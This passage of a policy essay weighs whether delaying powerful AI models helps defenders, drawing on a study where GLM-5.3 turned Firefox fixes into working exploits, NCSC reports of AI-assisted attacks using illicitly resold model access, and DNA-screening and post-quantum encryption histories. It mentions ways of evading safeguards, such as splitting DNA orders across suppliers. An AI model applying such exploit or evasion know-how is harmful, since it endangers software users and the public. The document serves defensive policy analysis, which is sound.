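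Site owners could not have installed a patch before it existed, so their rush doesn't show that they had wasted the previous months, even though it looks like the frantic work after years of neglect that the objection predicts. Researchers and maintainers had done the hardest part, finding the flaw and preparing a repair, before most attackers knew about it. The flaw that somebody noticed in 2024 and left alone is better evidence of neglect, as are the old versions of PHP that organisations kept using because they still worked.

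Mozilla's repairs earlier in the year had not made Firefox safe. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users. The model built a successful attack on every one of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack could have stolen files from someone who merely visited a prepared web page. The fastest took 12 hours. Each attack was cheap, but the researchers spent over $100,000 in total, including the cost of setting up a realistic test. A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack.

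The study also helped defenders. The attacks on the newest versions relied partly on an unpublished flaw, which had either survived Mozilla's work with Mythos or entered the code later. Ament and colleagues reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. Supporters of open weights expect this sort of help from outsiders. But the researchers paid to use GLM-5.3 through hosted services, so having a provider that allowed the work mattered more than having a copy of the weights. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which still leaves time for attackers who need less than two days.

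### Weaknesses that earlier attacks had not removed

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI. The agency found that attackers were combining software written for authorised security tests with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October. The agents worked quickly, searched exhaustively and cost little, but for the time being they were also easy to detect.

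The NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that standard good practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. An AI agent could find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. In *Cyber chief*, a news release for its annual review, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed.

These are much the same old weaknesses that Saxe wants repaired, and they count against the objection. Circulation had for years given defenders the incentive, the data and the concrete threat that they supposedly lack without it, but even basic defences had not followed.

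Slow defenders don't necessarily have a low $e$, because a low $e$ means they work much faster once attacks begin. Suppose a company removes 2% of its old weaknesses each month before a strong model circulates and 2.5% each month afterwards. Then $e$ is 0.8, and removing all the weaknesses at the later pace takes 40 months. Withholding the model for five months would shorten the exposure window from 40 months to 36. The company is exposed for a very long time either way, but withholding barely delays its defence.

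But the NCSC's evidence has limits. It mostly concerns attacks that somebody noticed, and attackers choose easy victims. A company that tightened its security after an earlier attack would be less likely to be among those victims. If every organisation followed good practice, attackers would turn to harder methods, including exploiting new flaws they found with AI. The NCSC's finding applies to what attackers did in the autumn of 2026, which was probably much less than the best models made possible.

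### Whether an open Mythos would have been "fine"

Earlier in the autumn, Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less "fine" if Mythos had come out with open weights in April. He based this on GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached the same level and whose weights had been public for over a month with little visible effect. He accepted that an open Mythos would have led to more attacks, but expected it to speed up existing trends rather than cause a sudden change. He was responding to people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals.

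The comparison is weaker than it looks, because GLM-5.3 arrived nearly five months after the Mythos announcement. By then Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws, other partners had been repairing theirs, and companies had begun to install updates faster. September could have been quiet because Mythos was never very dangerous or because the preparation worked. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new model. By 3 November, British officials had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being discovered, according to Martin, but they warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months.

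After the PHP emergency and several other serious flaws, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He largely stood by it but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" described an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software, and he gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability rather than a collapse. He still thought people were good at muddling through. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack, since someone using the Firefox method would also have to get victims to visit the page.

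His revision is about how bad the autumn was, which doesn't settle what would have happened in April. All 271 of Mozilla's flaws were already in the browser when Mozilla began testing it with Mythos. If Mythos had been open, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while Mozilla was still repairing them. Mozilla would have worked even more urgently, and outside researchers could have helped, but open-source maintainers would have faced the same backlog while attackers were able to find the same flaws. Lambert may be right that society would have recovered, but it would probably have suffered more damage first.

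### Open models as a defence

Lambert also thinks open models provide some balance between attackers and defenders. The usual example is Hugging Face, which investigated its July break-in with GLM-5.2 after commercial models refused to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". According to The Next Web, he told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week but a hospital can't. David Chismon of the NCSC also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

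Delangue is right that people can copy a good defence easily, but somebody has to install each copy. Hugging Face had engineers who could run a large model on the company's own hardware during an emergency, and very few hospitals have such engineers. Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 to find out what an intruder had done, not to keep one out. The Internet Archive's experience is better evidence for local models, since its staff used them to test repairs before putting the site back online, though they wrote those repairs with Claude, a closed model.

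A developer can reduce the problem of refusals without publishing weights. By May, Anthropic had begun a programme that lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards, after checking that their work is legitimate. The programme is less useful to a small organisation that discovers a break-in and has never applied.

### Other explanations for the results

Nobody can observe how 2026 would have gone if Mythos had been published in April or kept completely secret. Anthropic also gave the warning and the partial access at the same time, so their effects are difficult to separate. The individual cases help a little. Mozilla needed access to the model to find so many flaws, whereas the companies that called Accenture had only heard the news. The maintainers of curl got access but gained almost nothing, because they had already searched their code thoroughly.

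The capability was also not entirely private during those months. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released at about the same time, was very close to an early version of Mythos Preview in hacking ability, though well behind the version that Anthropic's partners received. Attackers who got past OpenAI's controls, or bought access from an illegal reseller, may have had a fairly strong model months before GLM-5.3, which would have left defenders less time to prepare for them than the dates suggest.

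The defenders also differed too much for one value of $e$ to fit them all. A browser maker with its own engineers and early access did a great deal before August. By 22 May, volunteers with the same information had patched a seventh of the serious flaws reported to them. Most of the autumn's victims relied on others for patches. A school, for example, doesn't write the software that runs its printers and could not have repaired it with Mythos, so it needed PaperCut to produce a patch and its own staff to install it. To measure $e$ for such organisations, researchers would need to know how quickly the same schools, hospitals and companies installed updates before and after August 2026.

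## Defences built before any attack: DNA screening and new encryption

Every school that used PaperCut had to install the patch itself, but some defences depend on far fewer people. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence must first get the DNA, usually from a company that makes it to order. If those companies refuse dangerous orders, they protect everyone, including people who know nothing about the threat. Some have screened orders for over twenty years, although there is no known attack with made-to-order DNA. This is good evidence that defence doesn't have to wait for attackers, but the history of screening law gives the objection a good deal of support.

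### How a company screens an order

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe several versions of the process, which broadly share these steps:

1. The customer sends the company a DNA sequence, with a name, an institution and a delivery address.
2. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. American guidance from 2010 recommends checking both strands of the DNA and also the proteins they encode, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein.
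3. The company verifies the customer's identity and looks for warning signs, such as an odd method of payment or a stated purpose that doesn't fit the person's job. If the software has flagged the order, the company also asks what the DNA is for.
4. A human expert reviews the flagged order and accepts it, asks for more information about the customer, or rejects it.
5. If the company still has doubts, it refuses the order and can report it, in the United States to the FBI. It keeps records so that investigators can trace the order later.

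A company can do all this without having seen an attack, because scientists have already studied most of the pathogens and toxins it would want to keep from a stranger. The American government keeps a list of regulated ones, called select agents. The company also doesn't need to predict a target, since it can refuse the order whatever the customer intends to do with the DNA.

Anyone can test the system by placing a mock order. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name and the address of a London house to buy a harmless fragment of smallpox DNA, 78 of the genome's roughly 185,000 letters. In 2024 Esvelt and two colleagues reported that 36 of 38 companies had been willing to supply disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. The industry's consortium replied that the companies knew the orders came from well-known laboratories at MIT, and that its members had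 followed the screening rules correctly. The test doesn't show how the companies would have treated a stranger. But if they followed the rules and still accepted the orders, it revealed a weakness in the rules without an attacker, just as Microsoft's later test revealed one in the screening software.

### What prompted each step

As screening developed, companies and officials were mostly reacting to scientists and journalists, not to attackers. Epstein and colleagues call this development "reactive", but that description gives the objection little support.

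In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook University announced that they had made live poliovirus from short pieces of DNA that anyone could buy. Specialists were not surprised, since others had produced the virus from copied DNA in 1981. But the Stony Brook group did not need a virus to start from, and one of its members told *The New York Times* that the work was a warning about terrorism. Officials then began to take the risk more seriously.

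| Step | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| After 2001: the DNA maker Blue Heron agrees to test screening software | The 11 September and anthrax attacks |
| 2006: seven companies form a consortium to agree on security practices | Fear of misuse and of badly written laws |
| 2009: the companies agree on common screening protocols | Rising concern, and a wish to influence government rules |
| 2010: the American government issues voluntary guidance | The polio work and a 2006 report by official advisers |
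| 2023: the guidance is extended to shorter DNA and more organisations | The horsepox synthesis and better DNA technology |
| 2024: screening becomes a condition of federal research money | Concern about AI |
| 2026: the government adds its own tests and penalties | A new president's order to replace the 2024 rules |

Only the first step followed an attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, which did not involve synthetic DNA. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) say the Covid pandemic also contributed to the later steps by making politicians care about biological threats in general. They count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 in the four years from 2022. Their count includes reports, letters and bills that never passed, so political activity has grown much faster than legal obligations.

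The companies had reasons to act early that a hospital or water company usually lacks. They knew that a disaster involving synthetic DNA would hurt sales across the industry. They also feared prosecution. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to make the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless relative used as a vaccine, and companies worried that filling an ordinary order might help someone commit a serious crime. According to Epstein and colleagues, the founders of the 2006 consortium wanted sensible rules in place before anything bad happened.

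Competition pushed companies toward weaker screening. In 2009 two of the largest DNA makers proposed a fully automatic check against a list of worrying sequences that they would keep up to date, which was faster and cheaper because no expert had to look at the results. Critics said it would miss more, and the companies dropped it within months. But the pressure remained. DNA keeps getting cheaper while an expert's time does not, so screening takes a growing share of the price, and a company that skips it can undercut the others.

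### How much of it is law

In December 2006 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended mandatory common standards for screening, and said federally funded researchers should buy only from companies that met them. The government chose voluntary guidance instead, partly because officials could update it more easily than a law. A 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most companies complied and, like the advisers, suggested tying research money to screening.

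The White House finally did this in 2024, with a framework due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the replacement took 18 months. Meanwhile, Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who didn't know which rules applied to them.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main terms of the new policy, which came out on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more DNA letters with a screening system that NIST, the government's standards agency, has tested. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding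 immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, almost 21 years after the advisers' recommendation, and it doesn't cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A later president can also change the policy without asking Congress.

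Rules elsewhere are no stricter so far. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a mandatory system in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. A New Zealand bill has stalled because of a dispute over genetically modified organisms. China has no national screening policy, although some of its largest DNA makers belong to the industry consortium. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could influence about half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

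Two bills in Congress would go further. The Senate bill, introduced in January 2026, would require every company selling to American customers to screen, and would check compliance through audits and mock attacks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The House bill dates from 31 August and went to a committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The proposal has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American DNA makers, among the signatories of an open letter in June. If a measure that the regulated companies want takes this long, less popular ones will probably take longer.

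After the anthrax letters killed five people in the autumn of 2001, Congress took only about nine months to pass a law requiring laboratories to register their dangerous pathogens and submit their staff to security checks. If it could have passed a screening law as fast after an attack with synthetic DNA, then $e$, the pace of work before circulation relative to the pace afterwards, would be less than a twentieth for this part of the defence. The comparison is rough, because the laws do different things and officials had good reasons to experiment with voluntary rules first. But it supports the weak form of the objection for legislation, even though the companies began work early.

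The objector can also point out that DNA companies were operating throughout, so the capability was already circulating. This is true of skilled virologists, who could have misused the companies' services in 2002. It is less true of the people AI might help. Most of them could have done little with the DNA at the time, so screening was in place well before any danger from them.

### Gaps in the net

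In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports several experts' reactions to the November policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening, but noted that NIST has a lot to do in a short time with uncertain funding. Esvelt thought someone could still get around the 50-letter limit by splitting an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that there are other ways to obtain or alter a pathogen. The rules cover new benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, but not the many already in use.

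Technology may also make DNA suppliers less of a bottleneck. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) accept this in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that has championed screening. They write that researchers have become better at assembling genomes from short pieces, so checking gene-length orders is no longer enough. They also warn that AI agents may get past many current checks, and that screening might become less reliable than they had hoped. As far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop DNA synthesis machines. A defence finished early can therefore need rebuilding by the time an attack comes, which is a reason to judge it by how quickly its owners can update it.

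Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 are that more than 80% of suppliers screen orders, and that 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If each supplier has an 80% chance of screening, and those that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders, an attacker who picks a supplier at random fails 72% of the time. But with three independent attempts, at least one succeeds 63% of the time, so refusing orders is fairly weak protection against a patient attacker. There is also a 98% chance that at least one of the three orders raises an alarm, so screening protects people much better if suppliers report suspicious orders and the police act before the attacker can use the DNA. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax, because an attacker who knew could order from those suppliers instead of choosing at random.

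In *Competitive Compliance* (2026), Hovde, Weathers and Franz, who favour a mandate, cite a British estimate that every £1 spent on screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits. Such an estimate depends heavily on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows. But a single engineered pandemic could cost trillions, so screening would be worth its modest cost even if it had only a small chance of preventing one.

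### Replacing encryption before anyone can break it

Encryption offers a clearer test of the objection, because defenders began replacing existing methods before any attacker could have the capability they feared. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers first agree on a secret key. For decades, the methods for this relied on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. One such problem is factoring, since two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but extremely hard to recover from their product.

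In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum states instead of ordinary bits, could factor large numbers quickly. To factor a number $N$, the method takes another number $a$ and uses the remainders from dividing $a$, $a^2$, $a^3$ and so on by $N$. These remainders repeat every $r$ steps. If $r$ is even, the numbers $a^{r/2}-1$ and $a^{r/2}+1$ usually share factors with $N$. With $N = 15$ and $a = 7$, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1 before they repeat, so $r = 4$. The number $7^2 - 1 = 48$ shares the factor 3 with 15, and $7^2 + 1 = 50$ shares the factor 5. For a number with hundreds of digits, an ordinary computer would take far too long to find $r$, but a quantum computer could find it quickly. A variant of the method breaks the other common ways of agreeing on a key.

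So defenders knew what the attack would be decades before anyone could carry it out. They also had an unusual reason to hurry. A spy agency can record encrypted messages now, store them, and read them once it has a quantum computer. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let $x$ be the number of years that data must stay secret, $y$ the years needed to replace the encryption, and $z$ the years until a capable quantum computer exists. Some data will be exposed if

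$$x + y > z.$$

Suppose a hospital needs ten years to switch to new encryption, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption arrives in 15. Patient records that must stay private for 30 years are already at risk, because an attacker can copy them now and decrypt them later. Only data that loses its value within five years is safe throughout the switch. But finishing a month earlier would still protect a month's worth of records for good, whatever other hospitals do.

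NIST asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and accepted 69 proposals for the first round. Researchers then spent years trying to break one another's designs with ordinary computers. In 2022 one of them broke a finalist called Rainbow over a weekend on a laptop, and two others broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour. These failures did the public no harm, since hardly anybody depended on either design. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024. The main standard for agreeing on keys relies on the difficulty of solving large systems of equations that contain small random errors. Browsers combine it with an older method, so an attacker has to break both.

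Governments have set deadlines for moving to the new encryption. In 2022 the United States adopted a target of 2035 for its own systems, and in 2024 it estimated the cost at about $7.1 billion. In March 2025 the NCSC told British organisations to plan their move by 2028, protect their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. Under an EU plan from June 2025, member states should start by the end of 2026 and cover high-risk uses by the end of 2030.

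The web moved much faster than these dates suggest. Cloudflare found that about 2% of the connections it handled used quantum-resistant key agreement in early 2024, and that more than half of web traffic from human users did by late October 2025. Google had turned it on in Chrome, Apple had done the same in the iPhone's software, and Cloudflare supported it for the sites it serves. Most users got it in an ordinary update without noticing. No quantum computer at that time could break the older encryption, so the defence was in wide use before the capability existed, which refutes the strong form of the objection.

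A supporter of the objection could answer that recording messages is itself an attack, and that it gave defenders their incentive. This is partly right, but the supporter would still have to give up the other two premises. Defenders designed, tested and installed a defence with only a proof on paper, without any decrypted messages to study or victims to point to.

Digital signatures show how much that incentive mattered. A bank's website uses a signature to prove that it is not an impostor. A quantum computer could forge one, but attackers gain nothing by recording signatures today, because no one can forge a signature to impersonate the bank until such a computer exists. NIST published standards for signatures and key agreement on the same day, yet public websites had hardly begun to adopt the new signatures by late 2025. The missing incentive is not the whole explanation, because the new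 signatures are also much larger and slow down connections. Still, engineers facing the same threat worked first on key agreement, where delay was already doing harm.

The slow start also supports the objection. NIST asked for proposals 22 years after Shor's discovery, and the standards took another eight. Waiting made sense because a useful quantum computer seemed very distant for most of those years, but the same process would be too slow for an AI capability that open models can match within months. Defenders could not invent a replacement for encryption during a six-month delay in a model's release.

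### Creating demand by contract

When defenders lack a reason to pay for a defence, someone else can promise to pay for it. In an advance market commitment, donors contract to buy a product, usually a vaccine, before the maker has built the factory or even finished the research. A vaccine maker must spend heavily at the start, and once it has built the factory, buyers for poor countries can push the price down to little more than the cost of each dose. The commitment addresses this fear, which otherwise leads companies to build a small factory or none.

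The main example is pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and killed about 800,000 children under five in 2000. In 2009 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion for vaccines against it. Any company whose vaccine met a published specification could claim a share of the money in proportion to how much of the annual target of 200 million doses it promised to supply. In return, it had to supply the promised doses each year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each.

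GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year at first. This was 15% of the target, so each qualified for 15% of the money, or $225 million. They received it as an extra $3.50 a dose, which raised the price to $7 until the money ran out. Each company's subsidy covered about 64 million doses, a little over a fifth of what it had promised to deliver.

The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the programme had helped to immunise over 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They also found that use of the vaccine in the poorer countries caught up with the rest of the world about five years faster than it did for the rotavirus vaccine, for which donors had made no such commitment. Kremer had helped to develop the idea, so he had an interest in its success.

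Nobody disputes that the vaccine saved lives, but people disagree about how much the contract added. Both companies had nearly finished their vaccines for rich countries before the contract took effect, so it did little to encourage research. Médecins Sans Frontières and other critics argued that the price was too high and that donors were subsidising companies that would have sold the vaccine anyway. The rotavirus vaccine is also an imperfect comparison because the two vaccines differed in price and supply. The contract probably led the companies to build more capacity sooner, but there is no way to tell how much a simple bulk purchase would have achieved.

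It is also weak evidence about defence before an attack, because the disease was already killing children. Doctors had patients to study, companies could run ordinary trials, and everyone knew what the vaccine had to do, so the only thing missing was a buyer with money. The case shows that a contract can supply an incentive when the data and the concrete threat already exist.

An American programme comes closer to the situation the objection describes. Project BioShield, which Congress created in 2004, set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. Under a 2007 contract, the government bought 20 million doses of a new smallpox vaccine, although smallpox had infected nobody since 1978. The vaccine proved useful in 2022 against an outbreak of mpox, a related disease, but by then nearly all the stockpiled doses had expired. The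 government cancelled another BioShield contract, for $877 million of anthrax vaccine, in 2006 after the company ran into technical trouble. A guaranteed buyer can get a defence built against an attack that has never happened, but someone has to keep paying to maintain it, and the money doesn't ensure that the product works.

### What makes early defence possible

These cases have four things in common. A few organisations could act on behalf of everyone else, they knew what kind of threat to expect, they could test the defence without waiting for an attacker, and somebody could order the work or pay for it. Hardening many small organisations, such as schools, against hackers meets only some of these conditions.

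| Condition | DNA screening | Web encryption | Vaccine contracts | Small organisations' computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few need to act | DNA suppliers | Browser makers and large hosting companies | A few vaccine makers | No, each has its own systems |
| Known kind of threat | Listed pathogens and toxins | Shor's method | A known disease | Mostly old weaknesses |
| Test without an attacker | Mock orders | Public attempts to break the designs | Trials in people or animals | Practice break-ins, one organisation at a time |
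| Someone to order or pay | Research funders, for part of the market | Governments and large technology companies | Donors or a government | Often nobody |

The four conditions make an early start possible but don't guarantee success, since the failed anthrax vaccine met all of them. Some missing conditions are also easier to make up for than others. DNA companies screened voluntarily for years before anyone ordered them to, because there were few of them and they shared a reputation. Not knowing the threat is much harder to make up for, even for a government with plenty of money, because it could easily pay for the wrong defence.

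Marks gives two examples of what a developer should have to do before publishing a model. One, making the remaining DNA suppliers screen their orders, meets every condition on this list if a government is willing to act. The other, building a very reliable detector for AI-written scam e-mails, fails the second condition and only partly meets the third.

Schools know most of the weaknesses that attackers will use, as the NCSC found in the autumn of 2026, and a hired expert can test for them. But a test of one school's network reveals little about the next, and thousands of head teachers would have to find the money and staff. A law could require schools to spend a minimum on security. This worked in Hastings and Sethumadhavan's simulation when the minimum was set at the right level. But a school with no technician might spend the money on a product that nobody has time to configure.

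Governments have also attached conditions to public money to improve cybersecurity, as American officials now do for DNA screening. Since 2014 Britain has required companies bidding for certain government contracts to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers basic precautions such as installing updates. More than a decade later, only a small minority of British businesses hold one. Most small businesses never bid for such contracts, whereas most American university biologists depend on federal grants.

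Reducing the number of people who have to act would probably work better. A regional team could run the computers of several hundred schools, or schools could rent printing and e-mail services from companies that maintain them centrally. Software makers could install urgent patches automatically, as browser makers already do. The drawback is that a flaw in a shared service exposes everyone who uses it, but PaperCut's customers already shared that risk. If PaperCut had been able to install its patch directly on their servers, it could have protected most of them within the four days before the second campaign began, provided the schools had agreed and the patch hadn't stopped their printers.
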